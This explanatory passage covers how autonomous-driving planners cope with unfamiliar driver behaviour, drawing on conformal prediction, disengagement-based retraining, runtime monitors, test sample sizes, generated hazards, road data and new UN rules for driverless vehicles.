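A planner could require larger margins if it could detect unfamiliar drivers around it. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to act on this kind of uncertainty. It used conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value a chosen fraction of the time.

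Their predictor estimates how close the nearest car will be three steps later, on a scale where 1 means contact. A running error allowance $q$ follows the rule

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each miss raises the allowance nine times as much as each hit lowers it, so it settles where about one prediction in ten misses. When the predicted closeness plus $q$ reaches a threshold, a safe policy takes over from a fast one.

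The guarantee covers the share of misses in any window of $W$ steps, which is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{M+\eta}{\eta W}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible error. With $M = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, up to 21% of predictions may miss over 100 steps. This is a guarantee about predictions, not collisions, and all the misses could come at dangerous moments.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-lane highway with 50 other cars, where a run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. They trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s. When they then raised the limit to 40 m/s, the fast policy's average run fell from 33.6 to 19.4 seconds, while the switching policy's fell only from 38.7 to 37.8. The switching policy also drove more slowly, averaging 24 m/s compared with the fast policy's 35 m/s. But it was faster than five alternative methods at equal run lengths.

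The test changed the ego vehicle's permitted speed and not the other drivers' behaviour, so it says little about a behaviour shift.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy that received $q$ as an input and could learn its own response to it. Its runs lasted only 25.0 seconds at the higher limit. The researchers suggest that the policy never learned what to do when $q$ was large because $q$ was always small in training.

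Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tested a planner under changes in how other agents moved. The planner measures the sideways speed of the agents around it, generates typical prediction errors for that kind of traffic, and adds a margin in case the generated errors are inaccurate. In a simulated corridor with two other agents, it met its 90% target for prediction coverage in all ten test settings and almost always avoided collisions. The coverage guarantee requires a known limit on how far the real errors differ from the generated ones, and it fails if a new kind of driver pushes the difference past that limit.

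Rahaman and colleagues also leave out how others respond to the ego vehicle. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) shows that if the ego vehicle becomes more cautious because its predictions are uncertain, the drivers around it change their behaviour, and the old error estimates no longer apply. Its method recalibrates these estimates repeatedly as the ego vehicle's driving changes. In scenes with two or three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

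### Learning from takeovers

*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches recordings of disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the automated car, for unfamiliar behaviour by other road users. A network learns from the policy's training history how other road users usually move. For each road user in the recording, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under the distribution of these positions, the method marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. It presumes that the earliest such behaviour before the takeover was the cause.

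The method then builds simulated scenes around that moment and retrains the policy in them. Some scenes replay the unusual behaviour, and others let the road user react. Zhou and colleagues used robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou to reconstruct 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car cutting in. They used less than 5% of the cases for training.

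| Training method | Rushing across: collision (%) | Rushing across: passed (%) | Cutting in: collision (%) | Cutting in: passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay of the recordings | 45 | 55 | 42 | 58 |
| Randomly chosen cause | 12 | 49 | 35 | 50 |
| DRARL | 0 | 82 | 6 | 81 |

When the cause was chosen at random, the policy learned to wait too much and got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases. DRARL's policy got stuck in 18%, which were all the crossing cases it didn't pass. The results suggest that finding the right moment matters, but the comparison leaves out the original policy, so the total improvement is unknown. The method has no statistical guarantee.

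Zhou and colleagues also tested for false alarms. In 2,400 frames of ordinary driving, the detector flagged unfamiliar behaviour in 7.5%, or 0.3% when limited to road users within 20 metres. The 0.3% rate is good for sorting recordings, but on a moving car that checked every half second, it would mean about 21 false alarms an hour. Live alarms would also come late, because the detector compares a road user's position with a forecast made one second earlier.

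### Warning in time

In the junction example, a delay of one second doubled the braking the other car needed. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) tested a shorter delay in simulated driving where an expert controller takes over from a learned planner when a collision is near. Taking over 0.3 seconds later than the default raised the rate of collisions with the road user that had triggered the takeover from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement.

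The constant-velocity forecast in PDM+PPO may not give enough warning. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) tested collision warnings in driving where a person and an automated system share control. A constant-velocity forecast gave at least half a second's warning in 22.0% of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. A model that continually adjusted to the driver's cognitive limits did so in 89.5%, and gave at least two seconds' warning in 58.5%.

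More time to respond helps prevent collisions only if the planner uses it. *OnCue* (2026) varied how long planners had to respond to road users who emerge from behind an obstruction. With the longest response time, the planner PDM collided with cyclists in 5.5% of cases instead of 59.1%. Another planner, LatentDriver, collided more often when it had longer to respond, perhaps because with little time it had driven past before the other road user arrived.

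A more sensitive monitor warns earlier but also raises more false alarms. *BATON* (2026) tested models that predict when a human driver will take over from a driver-assistance system. At one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted only 28% of takeovers. In *RoG-DAgger*, the expert sometimes found no safe plan, but only 21% of those situations led to a collision, so a car that made an emergency stop whenever its checker found no safe plan would often stop needlessly.

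A check can also fail because it relies on the same faulty information as the planner. In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), a guard uses the planner's own map of the surroundings to steer planned paths back from the road edge. It acted in only 27 of the 113 cases in which the car left the road, because the map usually didn't show the edge. This is less of a problem in BehaviorBench, where the planner receives exact positions, than on a real car.

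### When the fallback is to stop

*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses a separate detector to check a driving policy's planned paths. If it rejects them all, it searches for a recovery manoeuvre such as creeping, steering around an obstacle or reversing. Most of the routes it newly completed had previously ended in collisions. On some routes, however, it found no acceptable manoeuvre and the run ended with the car stuck instead of crashed, which lowers the collision rate without raising the success rate.

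*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects a command if the predicted outcome is unsafe or would prevent the car from completing its trip. The car then slows down and stays in its lane, which may still not be enough to complete the trip if a car ahead never moves.

A learned fallback, like the original policy, can be unreliable in situations it did not train on. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) found that switching to a safe policy earlier did not steadily reduce safety violations. This could be chance, since there were only 50 trials per setting, but the paper also suggests that earlier switching put the safe policy in states it had not trained on. PDM+PPO has a similar weakness because its fallback learned to drive only among copies of itself.

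Hard braking also creates a risk of being hit from behind. Suppose, with invented figures, that two cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the front car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap between them shrinks by about 24 metres. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 6 metres. An earlier warning allows the gentler stop, but the front car then needs 37.5 metres to stop instead of 19.

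Under BehaviorBench's fault rules, most such rear-end collisions would count only as "other failures", the rate of which rose by 7.0 percentage points when PDM+PPO replaced plain PPO in IDM traffic. The published figures don't show how many of these failures were collisions.

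## Testing a planner before and after release

A test of how a planner copes with unfamiliar drivers can follow BehaviorBench's basic design, in which only the traffic changes. It needs a few additions, because the published results combine some kinds of failure and mostly come from one training run. A development team could proceed like this:

1. Choose the scenes in advance, and use the same ones in every kind of traffic, with the same starting positions and time limit.
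2. Train with some driver models and keep others for testing. Leave at least one unused until the final release decision.
3. Run a rule-based planner such as PDM through the same tests, to check whether the new traffic is harder for any planner.
4. For each kind of traffic, count the runs that end at the goal, in an at-fault collision, in another collision, off the road or in a timeout. Give a confidence interval for each rate.
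5. Train the planner several times with different random seeds and test every version.

The held-out drivers should use a different kind of model from the training drivers, so IDM cars with a longer headway are a weak test for a planner trained among IDM cars. A held-out model also loses its value as a test if engineers keep tuning the planner to do better on it. If they repeatedly adjust the reward until the planner improves among SMART cars, they have in effect fitted the planner to those cars, even though it never trained with them.

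### What an average can hide

On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the plain PPO planner's combined score was similar in log replay (39.7) and among cautious drivers (40.2), but Distelzweig and colleagues report at-fault collision rates of 21.2% in replay and 5.1% among cautious drivers. Crashes and timeouts both score zero, so frequent timeouts from waiting among cautious drivers lowered the score about as much as frequent crashes did in replay. On the random scenes, the planner scored slightly higher in replay (54.1 against 52.5), despite almost three times the at-fault collision rate.

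Averaging over kinds of traffic also hides differences between them. On the interactive scenes, the hybrid planner PDM+PPO had an average at-fault collision rate of 3.2%, but the rate was 11.5% in log replay and averaged 2.0% in the seven kinds of traffic that react to the planner. If the limit for release were 5%, the hybrid would pass on its overall average and fail in replay. Engineers may have good reasons to discount replay, since its cars can't respond to the planner, but they should decide that before they see the results.

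BehaviorBench's average also depends on which traffic models it includes. One reward-conditioned network drives the aggressive, normal, cautious and mixed traffic, so it accounts for half of the average. SMART, the most human-like reactive model, accounts for an eighth.

### How many runs a test needs

If each run has a collision probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of no collisions in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.5\%$ and $n = 600$, this is 4.9%. A planner with no collisions in 600 runs therefore has a true rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

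This rule also rejects many good planners. One with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 600 runs without a collision. If it had to do so in eight kinds of traffic, it would pass all eight less than 1% of the time. A longer test that allows a few collisions gives the same protection against a planner at the limit and is much fairer to a good one:

| Runs per kind of traffic | Collisions allowed | 0.1% planner passes one test | 0.1% planner passes all eight |
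|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 55% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 95% | 65% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 99.6% | 97% |

The team has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it extends the test whenever a collision occurs, an unsafe planner gets extra chances to pass.

Detecting a rise in the collision rate takes more runs than showing that the rate is low. To distinguish a rate $p_1$ in training traffic from a rate $p_2$ in new traffic, each kind of traffic needs about

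$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, $n$ is about 4,700. With BehaviorBench's 1,000 runs, the chance of detecting such a doubling is only about 25%. A rise from 0.5% to 4%, like the one the plain PPO planner had in IDM traffic, needs only about 280 runs, although the formula is rough when collisions are so few.

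Computing time is a minor obstacle. Distelzweig and colleagues simulated a 15-second scene in 1.84 seconds on one processor core, with the IDM formula controlling every car. At that speed, 4,700 runs in each of eight kinds of traffic would take 19 hours. The same runs would take about 12 days in the older nuPlan simulator. Learned driver models take longer to simulate, but the work is easy to divide among processors.

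A shortage of distinct scenes is a bigger problem, because repeated runs of one scene tend to end the same way. If each scene has $m$ runs whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Running 1,000 scenes five times each, with a correlation of 0.5, gives the precision of about 1,700 independent runs instead of 5,000.

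### From collisions per run to collisions per mile

An at-fault collision rate of 4% on difficult scenes does not translate directly into a rate on the road. The number of collisions per mile is

$$R = \sum_k f_k\,c_k$$

where $f_k$ is how often the car meets situations of type $k$ per mile, and $c_k$ is the probability that such a situation ends in a collision. A benchmark measures $c_k$. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a difficult scene every 10 miles. A rate of 4% then means a collision every 250 miles. If it meets one every 1,000 miles, the same rate means a collision every 25,000 miles. Interactive1k, a selection of difficult scenes, can't supply $f_k$.

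Other drivers can change both how often a situation occurs and how likely it is to end in a collision. If people in a new city cut in twice as often, and each cut-in is three times as likely to end in a collision, collisions from cut-ins become six times as frequent per mile. A test on fixed scenes would measure only the threefold increase.

### Tests with generated hazards

Recordings contain few emergencies, so some tests create them. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by editing one vehicle's path in an existing scene. They write the hazard as a formal condition, such as "the car ahead brakes, and the ego vehicle would hit it without reacting". A program looks for the smallest change to the other vehicle's path that meets the condition. It then computes a response for the ego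 vehicle that begins only after the hazard is visible. Separate checks reject scenes in which this response still leads to a collision.

In November 2026, the team compared mild hazards with harder ones in the same scenes. In the harder braking scenes, the car ahead brakes to a standstill, and the ego vehicle would need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. Just avoiding contact requires gentler braking, the median of which rose from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s² in one of the two scene collections. A failure in the table is an at-fault collision or a road departure.

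| Hazard (scene collection, number of scenes) | Planner | Failures, mild (%) | Failures, harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes (CommonRoad, 82) | Flow Planner | 14 | 57 |
| Car ahead brakes (CommonRoad, 82) | Diffusion Planner | 9 | 28 |
| Car ahead brakes (nuScenes, 64) | Flow Planner | 13 | 42 |
| Car ahead brakes (nuScenes, 64) | Diffusion Planner | 8 | 11 |
| Car cuts in, then brakes (nuScenes, 62) | Flow Planner | 9 | 58 |
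| Car cuts in, then brakes (nuScenes, 62) | Diffusion Planner | 2 | 15 |

In the first row, the share of runs without a failure fell from 86% to 43%, a drop of 43 percentage points (interval 32 to 52). Failures quadrupled, from 14% to 57% of runs. Nearly all the failures were collisions with the braking car.

The 14% failure rate is for milder generated braking, not ordinary traffic. In a separate set of 100 CommonRoad scenes with several kinds of hazard, Flow Planner failed in 4% of the unedited scenes and 18% of those with mild hazards.

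Both planners learned by imitating recorded drivers, so these results don't measure how a planner trained by reinforcement learning would respond. The results show that a learned planner can crash often in situations it could have escaped with moderate braking. But the harder scenes also demand more of any planner, so the results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar behaviour from the effect of difficulty.

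The failure rate also depends on how the hazards are generated. On nuScenes scenes, Flow Planner failed in 17% of the mild hazards from this method and in 46% of those from a simpler method that moved the other vehicle further. A pass mark is therefore meaningful only for a particular hazard generator.

Engineers who train a planner on generated hazards should test it on hazards from a different generator. Zeng and colleagues did this with Diffusion Planner, which they trained further on their harder scenes, using examples that kept a longer following distance. Its failure rate fell from 36.8% to 24.2% on hazards from their own method and from 55.3% to 43.1% on hazards from the simpler one. These improvements may be exaggerated, because the team chose the test scenes partly because the planner had failed or nearly failed in them without this training. The retrained planner also made less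 progress in the unedited scenes.

In July 2026, Gu, Yang and colleagues released a broader set of unusual situations in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They added people and vehicles to nuPlan scenes and had a language model control them, following written instructions. In one scene, pedestrians dash across the road to catch a bus. The set has more than 230 scenes of over 50 types.

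| Planner | How it was developed | Progress (0 to 1) | Safety (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | Rules | 0.855 | 0.767 |
| PLUTO | Imitation | 0.924 | 0.664 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 0.861 | 0.459 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 0.935 | 0.425 |

Diffusion Planner ranked first for progress among the eight planners in the test, but its safety score was among the lowest. These results are scores, not collision rates, and there are no matching results for the scenes without the added people, so they can't be used to calculate a collision ratio.

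The added people in this part of the test also did not react to the planner, because Gu and colleagues saved time by recording the people's movements once and replaying them for every planner. Testing one simple planner took 1.5 hours on these replayed scenes and 15.1 hours on a second set that used live agents.

### Evidence from public roads

People may drive differently around automated cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's own cars recorded. They found 706 cases of a driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo car, with a median gap of 7.58 metres, and 3,172 ahead of another vehicle nearby, with a median gap of 9.57 metres. Among cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

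Drivers may have learned that the Waymo car will make room. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* also cites an earlier field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car. Whatever the reason, a simulator that copies how people drive around each other would give the planner larger gaps than it would meet on the road.

But the smaller gaps don't show that Waymo's cars were in more danger. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of them, the gap was not closing when the other driver entered the lane. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer ahead of them (9.1% against 14.4%). However, the reported median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.10 metres, is larger than the median gap at entry. This can't be right if both are bumper-to-bumper distances, because the entry is part of the manoeuvre.

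When a planner moves to a new city or from streets to motorways, the roads, speeds, signs and drivers all change together, so a higher crash rate is harder to interpret. To isolate the effect of the drivers, a company could measure how often people in the new city yield and what gaps they accept, build a traffic model from those measurements, and use it to test the planner on maps of the old city. The NOMAD experiments moved planners to new cities only in simulation.

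Fleet statistics don't measure the planner alone either. Waymo's crash figures, which Fortune reported in November 2026, reflect the whole system, including sensors, maps and the company's choice of where to drive. Xiaomi's report on its reinforcement learning planner, DriveRL, gives no crash rates from public roads.

Crash counts also take a long time to reveal a change. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles. Detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 24 million miles in the old conditions and as many in the new ones, by the same calculation as for simulated runs. If the rate did double, the fleet would have had about 24 extra crashes by then. Detecting a doubling in a type of near miss that happens once every 100 miles takes only about 2,400 miles in each set of conditions. Counting near misses helps only if that type becomes more frequent when crashes do.

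### What the rules require

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. The vehicles must drive at least as safely as a competent human. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may differ because there are two texts, a global technical regulation and a regulation for approving vehicles.

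The rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring and a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft required manufacturers to describe the conditions in which the system may operate, including other road users and the traffic context. This could cover a change in how people drive, but the wording is ambiguous. In April 2026, the research group WMG proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* adding "or traffic behaviour" to a passage on safety cases, because the definition of operating conditions did not include it. Without such wording, a manufacturer could argue that a city with familiar roads and unfamiliar drivers falls within conditions it has already covered.

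The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules, which remain in force. Manufacturers must document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. The UK and the US both supported the UN rules, but a country may decline to adopt the global technical regulation if it gives its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

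US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants independent checks of safety cases. It also wants companies to report the miles driven in automated mode, because crash counts alone don't measure how safe a system is. To detect a behaviour shift, regulators would need those miles broken down by city and road type.

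The UN rules may still become more specific. A working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss monitoring and how to assess a "competent and careful" driver, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

### When to release

The best argument for a gradual release is that no simulator contains the drivers a planner will meet. If people cut in closer when they recognise an automated car, they will start doing so only once the cars are on the road. A held-out traffic model can also overstate the risk and keep a good planner off the road. A small fleet limits the harm while the company learns, since expected crashes equal the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, similarly calls the UN rules the start of an evolving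 framework and expects them to need refinement as the cars come into use.

The first argument for withholding release is that the people who share the road haven't agreed to take part in a trial. A few hundred simulated runs can reveal an eightfold rise in at-fault collisions without hurting anyone, while detecting a doubling from crash counts on real roads can take millions of miles. Monitoring the planner in one city also doesn't show how it will behave among different drivers in the next.

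The disagreement depends largely on how well results in held-out traffic predict results on the road. Failing a held-out test is more informative than passing it. If a planner's at-fault rate multiplies among several kinds of reactive drivers while a rule-based planner's hardly changes, it has a weakness that real drivers could plausibly expose. That is a good reason to delay release, because finding the cause in simulation costs little. Passing shows only that the planner can handle those particular driver models, so release should still start with a small fleet, and expansion should stop if near misses or crashes exceed limits set in advance.

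A company that already operates in several cities could test how well the simulations predict results on real roads. Before each expansion, it would publish the rates of near misses and blocked trips that its held-out traffic models predict for the new city. Afterwards, it would compare these predictions with the rates its cars recorded there.
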